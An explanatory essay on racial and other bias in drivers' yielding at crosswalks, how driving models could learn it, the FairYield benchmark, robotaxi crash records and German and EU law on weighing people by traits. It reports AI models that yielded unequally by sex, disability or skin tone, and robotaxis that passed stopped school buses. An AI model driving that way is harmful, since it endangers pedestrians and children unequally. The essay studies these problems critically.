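*Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, 2014) describes an experiment at a marked crosswalk without traffic lights in downtown Portland, Oregon. Three Black and three White men in their twenties, matched for height and build and dressed alike, took turns stepping up to the kerb as traffic approached. Each man tried to cross 15 times. The researchers analysed 88 of the 90 attempts, which involved 168 drivers.

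The Black men waited 9.79 seconds on average, 32% longer than the White men, who waited 7.40. About two cars passed a Black man before one stopped, compared with one car for a White man. The first driver to arrive stopped for 49% of the Black men and 56% of the White men, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gap appeared after the first driver had gone past. The published percentages imply that, among the men the first driver passed, a second car also passed about half of the White men but almost nine in ten of the Black men. The researchers suggest that drivers may copy the car in front.

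The men stayed on the kerb, where Oregon law does not require drivers to stop for them, so the experiment measured courtesy rather than lawbreaking. Because each group had only three men, some other difference between the groups could also have influenced drivers.

Kahn, McMahon and colleagues (2017), in *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, ran a similar experiment at another Portland crossing, this time including women. They tested the crossing before and after the city marked it with stripes, signs and a stop line. Before the change, a car stopped in 19% of 319 attempts, and waiting times did not differ clearly by race. Afterwards, a car stopped in 97% of 409 attempts, and the first driver stopped for 59% of White pedestrians and 49% of Black pedestrians, and for 61% of women and 51% of men.

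Waiting times still did not differ by race, so the second experiment did not reproduce the original's longer wait. It did find a gap in first stops, where the original had found no clear one. Drivers also stopped closer to Black pedestrians, staying behind the stop line for 30% of them compared with 54% of White pedestrians. Only one Black woman took part after the crossing was marked, but leaving her out did not change these patterns.

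Two experiments in Las Vegas produced less consistent results. In *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2017), a Black woman and a White woman crossed the road in a richer and a poorer neighbourhood. In the richer one, more cars drove through the crosswalk while the Black woman was in the road than while the White woman was. This is more dangerous than failing to stop for someone on the kerb. But drivers there were also less likely than those in the poorer neighbourhood to stop for the White woman at the kerb.

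In *Estimated car cost as a predictor of driver yielding behaviors for pedestrians*, Coughenour, Abelar and colleagues (2020) recorded how the drivers of 461 cars responded to four pedestrians, one Black and one White of each sex. Drivers yielded to the Black pedestrians 25% of the time and to the White pedestrians 31% of the time. After the researchers accounted for the pedestrian's sex, the value of the car, the street and the tendency of cars in the same crossing to behave alike, the odds of yielding were 1.06 times as high for the Black pedestrians, with a margin of error from 0.62 to 1.80. That range includes a substantial bias in either direction.

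The largest of these studies filmed ordinary pedestrians. Haddad, Podnar and colleagues, in *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*, analysed 2,767 encounters at two intersections in Austin, Texas, where drivers failed to yield 13% of the time. After accounting for factors such as the time of day and whether the person was crossing legally, they found that drivers were:

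- 22% more likely to fail to yield to people with brown or black skin than to people with white skin;
- 85% more likely to fail to yield to people who looked over 40 than to younger people;
- 113% more likely to fail to yield to people with visible signs of homelessness than to others.

The homelessness figure comes from only about 58 encounters, and the skin tone figure barely reached the usual standard of statistical significance. Analysts also had to judge pedestrians' age, skin tone and housing status from video. In UT Austin's *Unyielding Bias*, co-author Chandra Bhat concludes that "some lives seem to be valued less". The videos show what drivers did, but not whether they valued people differently or, for example, misread who was about to cross.

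Haddad and colleagues cite the 2020 Las Vegas experiment as further evidence that drivers yield less to Black pedestrians, but the experiment's final analysis does not support that conclusion. Their review also covers disability. An English study found no difference in yielding to people with a wheelchair or walking stick, but Goddard and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment in which drivers stopped more often for a pedestrian with a cane.

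### How a model could copy the pattern

Imitation training starts with recordings that pair what was visible at each moment with what the driver did. When a pedestrian is at the kerb, the driver either yields or drives on. Engineers adjust the model until it gives a high probability to the actions drivers took. With enough examples, the probability it gives to yielding approaches the share of drivers who yielded in situations that gave the model the same input.

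Let *s* stand for the traffic scene, including distances and speeds, and *g* for the pedestrian's appearance. A model that sees both learns

$$f(s,g) = P(\text{yield}\mid s,g)$$

A model that sees only the scene learns an average over everyone who appears in it:

$$f(s) = \sum_g P(g\mid s)\,P(\text{yield}\mid s,g)$$

Suppose drivers in one kind of scene yield to 59% of White pedestrians and 49% of Black pedestrians, as the first drivers to reach the marked crossing in Portland did. A model whose inputs include pedestrians' appearance can learn both rates. If it yields at random with the learned probabilities, it reproduces the ten-point gap. If it always takes the more likely action, it stops for every White pedestrian and no Black pedestrian, turning a moderate human bias into a total one. A model without information about appearance learns a single rate of about 55%, so under the same rule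 it stops for everyone.

The model can learn this pattern without race labels, because training rewards it for using any visible feature that helps predict what the driver did. But it may not, because learning a gap of a few percentage points would improve its predictions only slightly, and it may have too few examples of some groups to detect one. In most real scenes, the car's distance and speed would matter far more than the pedestrian's appearance.

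### What hiding appearance would and would not block

If the planner in a modular system receives only bounding boxes, positions, speeds and labels such as "pedestrian", it cannot copy a pattern that depends directly on skin tone or clothing. These can still affect whether the perception module detects the person. An end-to-end network that receives camera images has access to appearance throughout, unless engineers remove that information.

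Hiding pedestrians' appearance from a model does not remove features that correlate with it, and neighbourhood is the clearest example. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal numbers of pedestrians, and drivers yield to 60% of them in the first and 40% in the second, regardless of race. If 20% of the pedestrians in the first are Black and 80% in the second, and everyone else is White, drivers yield to 44% of all Black pedestrians and 56% of all White pedestrians. A model given only the car's location can reproduce this 12-point gap.

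The training data determine which neighbourhood's pedestrians a model yields to less often. In the 2017 Las Vegas experiment, the first car stopped for a pedestrian at the kerb 71% of the time in the poorer neighbourhood and 52% in the richer one. A model trained on those two crosswalks would learn to stop more often in the poorer neighbourhood.

A model could also pick up racial bias from the behaviour of other cars. If human drivers are more likely to pass a Black pedestrian once the car in front has done so, a model can learn to copy the car in front from position data alone. In traffic shared with human drivers, it would then repeat choices they had made partly because of the pedestrian's race.

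Pedestrians' own behaviour could have a similar effect, because people whom drivers often ignore may learn to hang back. A prediction module trained on their movements would forecast that they will wait, so the planner would not slow the car. In focus groups that Kahn and colleagues held with 12 Black residents of Portland, one participant described waiting at an intersection until a White person stepped up on the other side and a car stopped at once.

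Even a plain box around a pedestrian can hint at the person's age, since a short box can indicate a child and a slow-moving one an older person. Engineers could hide this information too, but the car needs some of it, for example to give a slow walker enough time to cross.

Engineers could instead remove recordings in which drivers failed to yield, reward yielding in a later phase of training, or add a rule that the car stops for anyone waiting at a crosswalk. If the car stops every time, no group can be at a disadvantage. An independent collision check would not achieve this, because a car can drive past someone on the kerb without any risk of hitting them.

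*Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*, a poster by Beliveau, Haddad and colleagues on the Austin study, likewise notes that AI could reduce biases in yielding, but training on biased data could preserve them.

### FairYield's text test

Some researchers propose using general-purpose AI models to make driving decisions because these models have broad knowledge of unusual situations. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built FairYield, a benchmark that tests language models and vision-language models, which also take images, for bias in yielding. To their knowledge, it is the first benchmark to do so.

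The researchers started with 23,812 street images, each showing one pedestrian. For the text test, they picked 3,346 in which the pedestrian was close to the car and began to cross in the next frame. An AI model described each scene in up to five sentences. The researchers then removed any mention of the pedestrian's sex and discarded descriptions that implied the car had to stop, which left 3,157 scenarios.

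They then made copies of each scenario, adding only the pedestrian's sex, ethnicity, religion, disability, age, skin tone or wealth, or two of these. The road, the traffic and the pedestrian's movements stayed the same, so any difference in the answers must come from the added words.

| Model | Median stop rate | Notable differences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | About 70% | 61% for women and 92% when sex was unstated; 10% for paralysed pedestrians |
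| Llama-3.1 | Almost 100% | 95% for paralysed pedestrians; at least 99.6% for every other description of disability |
| Mistral | Almost 100% | 98% for women and 97% for men; lower for several groups defined by disability or age |
| GPT-4o | Almost 100% | Most differences not significant; slightly lower for Muslim, Christian and Sikh pedestrians than for Jewish ones |

With 3,157 scenarios, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. GPT-4o's significant differences were as small as half a percentage point, or about 16 scenarios. Qwen-3's gap between women and pedestrians of unstated sex was about 980 scenarios, so in nearly a third of them, describing the pedestrian as a woman was enough to make the model drive on.

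All four models stopped least, or less than usual, for paralysed pedestrians. This may be because the models treated a paralysed person as unable to walk into the road, although the scenario described someone trying to cross. That cannot explain why Qwen-3 also had some of its lowest stop rates for people described as nonspeaking or as having ADHD.

The paper's title suggests that the models inherited their biases from human drivers, but the text results fit this poorly. Most of the studies Haddad and colleagues reviewed found that drivers yield more to women, whereas Qwen-3 stopped for them least. The studies of human drivers also found no disadvantage for pedestrians with canes or wheelchairs. Qwen-3 may instead have learned associations from general text that have little to do with driving.

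Other evidence suggests that such models do not simply reproduce drivers' judgements. In *Robusto-2*, Cespedes, Chincha and colleagues (2026) showed street videos from Lima and New York to 20 licensed drivers and ten vision-language models. The drivers from the two cities gave similar answers to questions about the scenes, but the models' answers often differed from theirs.

### FairYield's image test

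The same method is hard to apply to photographs, because researchers would need pictures of different people in exactly the same place and conditions. Yoldas and colleagues instead checked whether each vision-language model was consistent with itself:

1. They asked the model whether the pedestrian intended to cross, and whether stopping was both necessary and sufficient for the person to cross safely.
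2. They kept only the images for which the model answered yes to both.
3. They asked the model whether the car should stop.
4. In separate questions, they asked it to guess the pedestrian's sex, skin tone, ethnicity and other characteristics.
5. They compared how often the model stopped for each group that it had identified.

A consistent model would have the car stop in every image that passed the second step, but the median stop rates were 30% for Qwen-3-VL, 15% for SPHINX, 8% for Qwen-2.5-VL and 1% for LLaVA-NeXT. Models this inconsistent are unfit to decide when a car should stop, whatever their biases. The study could not include GPT-4o because it refused to guess people's characteristics.

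The direction of the bias differed between models. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of the people it classified as fair-skinned and none of those it classified as dark-skinned, which resembles the human bias in some American studies. But SPHINX stopped for 20% of the people it classified as Black and only 10% of those it classified as White. Qwen-3-VL stopped more often for women than for men (35% against 28%), whereas the text model Qwen-3 stopped least often for women.

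LLaVA-NeXT stopped for half of the people it identified as Indian and for fewer than 4% of the people in most other groups. If a model rarely assigns a label, a few images can produce an extreme rate like this.

The researchers acknowledge that this test is weaker than the text test. The images in each group show different scenes, so the group a model assigns may depend on lighting, distance or location. For example, a model may be more likely to label someone dark-skinned in a poorly lit picture, and less likely to stop because the person is hard to see. The second step can also hide bias, because if a model wrongly classifies people in one group as not intending to cross, those images are excluded before the comparison.

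### From biased answers to a biased car

FairYield's results do not show how a robotaxi behaves. FairYield tested mostly small models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, partly because larger ones are hard to run on board a car. GPT-4o, which it also tested, dates from 2024. None had extra training on driving data for the test. The models answered yes or no to a single description or still image, whereas a car sees the pedestrian move and can slow down gradually while it decides.

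The benchmark reveals a practical risk for systems in which one model describes the scene and another decides what to do. When the researchers generated their scenarios, the describing model mentioned the pedestrian's sex 258 times without being asked. Deleting such details before they reach the second model could help, since the tested models tended to stop more often when they had no information about the pedestrian's identity. But Mistral stopped less often when the pedestrian's sex was missing, and deleting every mention of disability could hide that a pedestrian is blind and cannot see the car.

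Neither FairYield nor any of these field studies links biased yielding data to a biased driving policy. To test for that link, researchers could train two copies of a driving model, one on recordings with a known gap in yielding and one on the same scenes with the gap removed. They could then vary only the pedestrian's appearance in a simulator and compare how often each copy stops. If only the first copy treated people differently, the training data would be the likely cause.

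Outsiders could test a robotaxi for biased yielding without access to its software by repeating the Portland experiment wherever the cars operate. They would need far more crossings than the original experiment had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as 59% against 49%, they would need about 390 crossings per group, and many more for a gap of two or three points. They would also need more than three pedestrians in each group, so that one person's way of standing at the kerb would not be mistaken for an effect of race.

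## Robotaxi crash records by type of road user

Most failures to yield injure nobody, so measuring the harm robotaxis do requires crash records. Waymo publishes the most detailed records, and they show far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than human drivers would have had. The records contain no information about children, although several federal investigations concern how robotaxis drive near schools and school buses.

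### Waymo's results

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It counts every crash in which something touched one of its cars in traffic, whoever was at fault.

The table covers crashes that injured at least one person. The intervals are calculated from the crash counts, with the human figures treated as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

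| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% | −84 to −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% | −74 to −94% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% | −63 to −92% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% | −94 to −98% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% | −36 to −58% |
| All injury crashes | about 1,023 | about 182 | −82% | −79 to −85% |

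Crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists made up about 13% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 20% of those expected from human drivers. These figures show no sign that Waymo made its passengers safer by shifting risk onto vulnerable road users as a whole.

The table does not show whether Waymo's own passengers or people in other cars were hurt, because Waymo has no category for occupants and federal crash reports give only the worst injury in each crash. Airbag data gives some indication. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo car were 95% less frequent than for human drivers. Subtracting these from all airbag crashes leaves those that set off airbags only in other vehicles, which were about 55% less frequent. People in other cars seem to have benefited too, but less than Waymo's passengers.

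Rear-end crashes help explain the difference. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. If needless braking were causing many crashes, they would be of the second kind. Waymo's cars may still brake needlessly at times, but not enough to be hit from behind more often than human drivers are.

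### How far to trust the comparison

Waymo calculates these figures itself from crash reports that it must file with NHTSA, and publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. An earlier peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles and also found statistically significant reductions in injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

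Drivers do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records and raises the human crash rate to match. Without this correction, the estimate for human drivers would fall from 93 pedestrian crashes to about 63. Waymo's reduction would still be 89% for pedestrians, 80% for cyclists and 73% for motorcyclists.

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that it is unfair to compare new robotaxis, full of safety equipment, with a human average that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change today's roads, which include those drivers and cars. That is a sensible question, but answering it does not show that a Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person driving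 a new car.

Robotaxis also often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about 52% of driverless crashes across all companies involved an empty car. In a sample of 167 driverless crashes, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. Among the 80 driverless crashes in which the robotaxi had passengers, 44% injured someone. Empty cars therefore explained about 42% of the gap. This matters least for the pedestrian and cyclist results, because an empty car can injure people outside it just as badly as an occupied one.

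The best independent check comes from IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which summarises a study by Teoh and colleagues. They read each crash report and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. The summary gives no separate figures for pedestrians or cyclists.

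IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because no other company released its driverless mileage. Outside researchers also rely on the companies' own descriptions of crashes. Jang used a language model to analyze these descriptions without the recorded points of contact. In 26 crashes, the points of contact showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way.

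### Children, night, disability and neighbourhood

Waymo breaks its results down by city, severity and type of crash, but not by the age or disability of the people hurt. A pedestrian rate 93% below the human one could therefore include a much smaller improvement for children or wheelchair users. If children had accounted for 10 of the 93 crashes expected at the human rate and 5 of the 7 that happened, their rate would be only 50% below the human one, compared with 98% for everyone else.

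Waymo does not separate day from night either. It explains that the human mileage data are annual averages, which cannot be split by time of day. This makes it hard to compare Waymo with human drivers at night, when about three-quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen. But Waymo knows when its own cars drive, so it could publish their injury rates by day and by night.

The gap in neighbourhood data is the easiest for outside researchers to fill. Waymo's downloads include its mileage in small map squares and the zip codes of most crashes. Researchers could combine these with census data on income and race to compare overall crash rates between neighbourhoods, but seven pedestrian crashes across five metropolitan areas are too few to compare pedestrian risk.

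Small numbers don't fully justify leaving out results for children. Suppose human drivers would have injured children in 10 of the 93 expected pedestrian crashes, and Waymo's cars did so in one. The upper 95% limit on Waymo's rate would be about 47% of the human rate. That estimate would be imprecise, but it would be good evidence of an improvement. Waymo already publishes results for motorcyclists based on only eight crashes.

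### What no deaths would prove

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so even hundreds of millions of miles reveal little about them. Suppose a fleet kills pedestrians at an average rate of λ per mile. The chance that it kills none in *N* miles is *e*<sup>−λ*N*</sup>. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which this chance is only 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda N} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

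Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no pedestrian deaths in 271.3 million miles, the limit would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. In 2025, the United States had 6,529 pedestrian deaths over about 3.3 trillion miles of driving, or 0.2 per 100 million miles. Even with no pedestrian deaths on record, the true death rate could therefore be more than five times the national average.

Average human drivers would also have a 58% chance of killing no pedestrians over this distance, since they would be expected to kill 0.54. A fleet would need to drive about 1.5 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show that its rate was below the national average.

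The limit is not an estimate of how dangerous Waymo's cars are. They injure pedestrians far less often than human drivers do, so it would be surprising if they killed pedestrians more often. But that inference from injuries would not hold if the cars avoided minor collisions while completely failing to detect a few people at high speed.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a meaningful comparison. Its figures imply about three crashes of any type that caused a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. If one of the three had killed a pedestrian, the upper limit would rise from 1.1 to about 1.7 per 100 million miles.

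A pedestrian died in a crash involving a Waymo in Dallas in August 2026, outside the period and cities these figures cover. A car hit a man who was crossing the street late at night and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. Axios Dallas (2026) cites a Forbes report that the police found no one at fault. Waymo's method does not account for fault, so a death like this could count against its cars even if they could have done nothing to prevent it. There are so few deaths that one such case can change the result considerably.

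### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped bus while students were getting off. Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

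The Austin school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to a letter from the district quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. In an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), NHTSA's Tanya Topka asked whether the company would do so.

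Waymo chose to change its software instead. According to the recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars often stopped but then set off again before the school bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. The notice also mentions features that keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles. If one of these features made the cars leave too soon, the software was putting traffic flow ahead of children's safety, even if nobody intended that.

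Waymo finished updating its cars on November 17, 2025, and filed the recall in December. In Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), a spokesperson said Waymo had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. The company also pointed out that the school-bus problem had injured nobody. Neither fact is strong evidence of how much danger children face at a bus stop. The pedestrian figure is an average over all pedestrians and places, and 19 school-bus passes without an injury are compatible with up to a 15% chance of injury on each pass, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

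The problem continued after the update. Education Week (2026) reported that by January 2026, Austin had documented 23 incidents, Atlanta's schools had documented nine, and the NTSB had opened its own investigation. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update.

The new inquiry covers 2,895 cars, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). In one incident, a car in Austin stopped behind a bus, received help from a human operator in Michigan and then drove past while the stop arms were still out. New driving software alone may not prevent such a case, because the operator's instructions and view of the scene also matter.

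Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. This may mean later updates worked. But the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a stopped bus without getting a citation. A fair comparison with human drivers would also need the rate at which they pass stopped buses.

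### Driving near schools

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA opened an investigation five days later, and its opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), lists one injury. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a tall SUV, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. According to the company's model of an attentive human driver, such a driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

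This comparison starts when the child comes into view. Koopman argues that such models should also account for whether the car had already slowed for its surroundings, such as a crowd of pedestrians. In this case, a slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so by Waymo's figures, a car travelling at just under 16 mph that braked equally hard over the same distance would have stopped before reaching the child.

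In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), but these cannot show how common the behaviour is. The agency estimates that about 1,000 cars are affected and lists no crashes or injuries. It has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

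If the allegation is true, the cars are saving their passengers a few seconds by putting children at greater risk. A car braking from 25 mph would still be moving at 15 mph at the point where one braking equally hard from 20 mph would have stopped.

In November 2023, The Intercept reported that internal materials from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, showed concern that its cars might not take extra care around children. The company also lacked data on some child behaviors, such as suddenly breaking away from an adult. Cruise replied that it gave children the highest safety priority. It had estimated that its cars might collide with a child once every 300 million miles, and said it had since improved on that rate.

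To confirm this estimate from experience, Cruise would have needed about 900 million miles without hitting a child, by the rule of three. Its cars had driven only a few million without a human driver, so it had to rely on simulations, which are least reliable for behaviour missing from the data.

### If every victim were a child

Koopman uses a thought experiment to argue that a lower death toll is not enough. In it, every car in the United States becomes self-driving tomorrow, and annual road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children on marked crosswalks in school zones, killed by speeding cars that ran red lights. In reality, fewer than 200 pedestrians under 15 died on American roads in 2024.

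Koopman does not expect anything like this to happen, but he thinks the public would rightly reject such cars. He calls patterns like this "risk hot spots" and considers them especially serious when they concentrate harm on a vulnerable group. In a milder version, people who can afford robotaxis face no risk of dying in them, but the risk to pedestrians triples. Based on the 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022, total deaths would still fall from about 40,000 to about 22,600.

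The obvious reply is that rejecting the cars also kills people. In the first example, a net 30,000 more people would die each year, or 82 a day. Their deaths are harder to picture because nobody can say in advance who they will be, but they are no less real. Waymo makes a related argument, citing a study in which the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, modelled the choice between introducing slightly safer cars early and waiting years for much safer ones. RAND found that introducing the cars early could prevent more harm.

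Koopman considers this reply a deflection. He accepts that saving lives is good, but would start with cars that do not endanger particular groups, even if they might save somewhat fewer lives overall. He does not say how many lives he would give up for this. Much of his case rests on what the public will accept, and the public could be wrong. To show that the public is right, he would need a moral objection to adding up harms across people, like the ones in the dispute over lane position.

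The choice is also less stark if engineers can fix the flaw, which is obvious in cars that speed through red lights. Waiting a year for the repair would lead to 30,000 more deaths, while each year of driving with the flaw would lead to 10,000 more deaths than driving without it. Waiting a year would therefore reduce total deaths only if introducing the cars immediately would delay the repair by more than three years. That could happen if a company lost its incentive to make the repair once its cars were earning money.

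Another option is to pause the cars only where or when they are dangerous, as Austin's school district requested. By Waymo's figures, its cars in Austin have 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.25 for human drivers. Even this limited pause would have led to about 2.7 more injury crashes if it had moved a million miles of driving to humans. Avoiding the 19 documented bus passes would have prevented as many injuries only if each pass had a 14% chance of injuring a child.

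The true chance was probably much lower. But human drivers would not have replaced the miles that Waymo's cars drive empty, and being run over beside a school bus is likely to be worse than a typical crash injury. The pause might still have increased total injuries, but it would have protected schoolchildren, and many of the people it put at risk would have been adults in cars.

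## Laws against weighing people by personal characteristics

When a self-driving car cannot avoid putting someone's life at risk, German and EU law forbid it from choosing between people by traits such as age or sex. These bans would not prevent the harm that Koopman worries about, because a fleet can hit a disproportionate number of children without weighing a child against an adult. Other safety rules address that problem more directly, but they mostly concern a car's overall risk. A company can find such a disparity only by recording the traits that its cars are supposed to ignore.

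### From an ethics rule to binding law

The ban goes back to the Ethics Commission, a group of 14 experts appointed by Germany's transport minister. A former constitutional court judge chaired it, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Rule 9 of its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), prohibits any distinction by age, gender or "physical or mental constitution" in unavoidable accidents. The rule also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

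Those last two statements seem to conflict, since a car that reduces injuries may save three people by hitting one. Germany's constitutional court had ruled that the state may not shoot down a hijacked plane to save more people on the ground. Asked about such a plane in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, commission member Christoph Lütge replies that the people on board are identifiable, whereas engineers who program a car to reduce casualties do not know who the victims will be. His reply defends counting people but cannot explain the ban on weighing them by traits. Engineers who programmed a car to favour the young would not know the victims either, so the objection to their program must be that it ranks lives.

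Germany made part of rule 9 law in 2021 by amending its Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909). Section 1e of the Act covers cars that operate without a driver in approved areas. If such a car cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, its accident-avoidance system must not weigh people differently based on personal characteristics. The Act has no matching clause for automated cars whose driver must be ready to take over.

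The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) links the ban to the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and the right to life. It lists age, sex and physical or mental constitution only as examples, so the ban may cover other traits too. The Act does not include the commission's ban on offsetting victims.

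*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU and contains almost the same ban. It also bars a car from prioritizing its occupants' lives over those of people outside it. This would rule out a planner that counts only its passengers' risk, at least in an emergency.

An EU expert group whose recommendations inspired the Munich planner proposed comparing each group of road users' share of the harm with its share of the time people spend on the road (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*). For example, if cyclists accounted for 2% of the time but 6% of the deaths, their ratio would be 3. Regulators could then require cars to reduce this ratio by slowing down near cyclists or giving them more room.

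The group says the change must not raise the total harm to any other category of road user above its current level. In the truck example, keeping away from the cyclist leaves the car's occupant with a risk of 2 units instead of 0.5. That would be acceptable if occupants of human-driven cars already face a risk of at least 2.

| Text | Binding? | When it restricts the use of personal characteristics | What it asks for vulnerable road users |
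|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics Commission | No | In unavoidable accidents | As little risk to them as possible in all driving |
| German Road Traffic Act, section 1e | Yes | When the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another | Nothing specific |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes | In the same situation, as part of emergency operation | Emergency manoeuvres should take vulnerability into account |
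| EU expert group | No | No separate ban for crashes | A fairer distribution of risk in all driving |

Enforcement in Germany depends heavily on the manufacturer, which must declare that its car meets section 1e. According to the German federal government, this declaration is enough during a transitional period if the authorities cannot yet check a technical requirement. But it gives little assurance about an end-to-end network that has learned a preference from human drivers without its engineers noticing. A regulator could test for such a preference by simulating the same unavoidable crash twice, changing only whether one of the people looks 30 or 70. A different path in the second run would show that the person's apparent age affects how the car responds.

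### Where ordinary driving ends

Read literally, an unavoidable risk to one life or another could include ordinary driving, such as choosing a lane position between the truck and the cyclist. The context suggests a narrower meaning, since the EU ban is in a section on emergency operation and the German government refers to dilemmas in its reasons for the law.

On the narrow reading, these clauses would let a car give older pedestrians less room in ordinary driving, as long as it did not use their age in the final second before a crash. Over millions of trips, that difference in room could well cause more injuries than the choices cars make in rare emergencies.

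The broad reading has a drawback too, because it could stop cars from taking extra care around children. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest giving more room to young children, wheelchair users and people with impaired vision, among others. On the narrow reading, a car could give these people more room in ordinary driving and still ignore personal characteristics in an emergency.

Software may have no clear point at which managing risk becomes a dilemma, and Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that this point may be hard to identify. They would accept whatever the car does in a dilemma if it distributed risk fairly beforehand and had no reasonable way to prevent the situation. A company that uses one cost function for all driving may decide that the safest way to obey the ban is to leave out personal traits. Its cars would then take no extra care around children.

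### Three systems under the ban

**A planner that uses age.** Suppose a planner adds up everyone's expected harm and gives each person *i* a weight *w*:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_i w_i\,p_i\,H_i$$

Age could enter this formula in three places. If age changes *w*, the planner breaks the ban whenever lives are unavoidably at risk. Giving older people half weight and giving children double weight both break it, because the ban also covers favourable treatment.

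A planner that uses age to estimate *p*, the probability of a collision, is probably within the law, because predicting that a child may run into the road does not give the child's life more weight.

The difficult case is *H*, the harm. A planner that triples *H* for a 70-year-old, in line with the crash figures Goodall cites, chooses the same path as one that triples *w*. Either way, the car spares one person and endangers another because of age, even though its engineers could argue that *H* records a medical fact and *w* a judgement of worth. The German government also names physical constitution as a forbidden ground. The ban would mean little if engineers could get around it by moving the age adjustment from *w* to *H*.

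A harm model that treats cyclists as more fragile is probably lawful in the EU. Cycling is a way of travelling rather than a personal characteristic, since the same person may be in a car the next day. The EU regulation also provides that a car's strategy for avoiding or reducing a collision should take road users' vulnerability into account. "Should" is weaker than the "shall" in the ban, but the sentence would make no sense if the ban covered every difference in fragility. German law is less clear, because section 1e contains no such sentence.

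Wheelchair users show why it is hard to separate types of road user from personal characteristics. The EU regulation lists them as a type of road user, alongside cyclists and pedestrians, but using a wheelchair usually reveals something about a person's physical constitution. Engineers could avoid the question by using one harm formula for everyone not enclosed in a vehicle, as the Munich planner does.

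That formula still includes body mass, which is arguably a personal characteristic, but giving every pedestrian the same mass would hardly change the result. When a 1,500 kg car hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian's change in speed is only about 3% larger for a 25 kg child than for a 75 kg adult.

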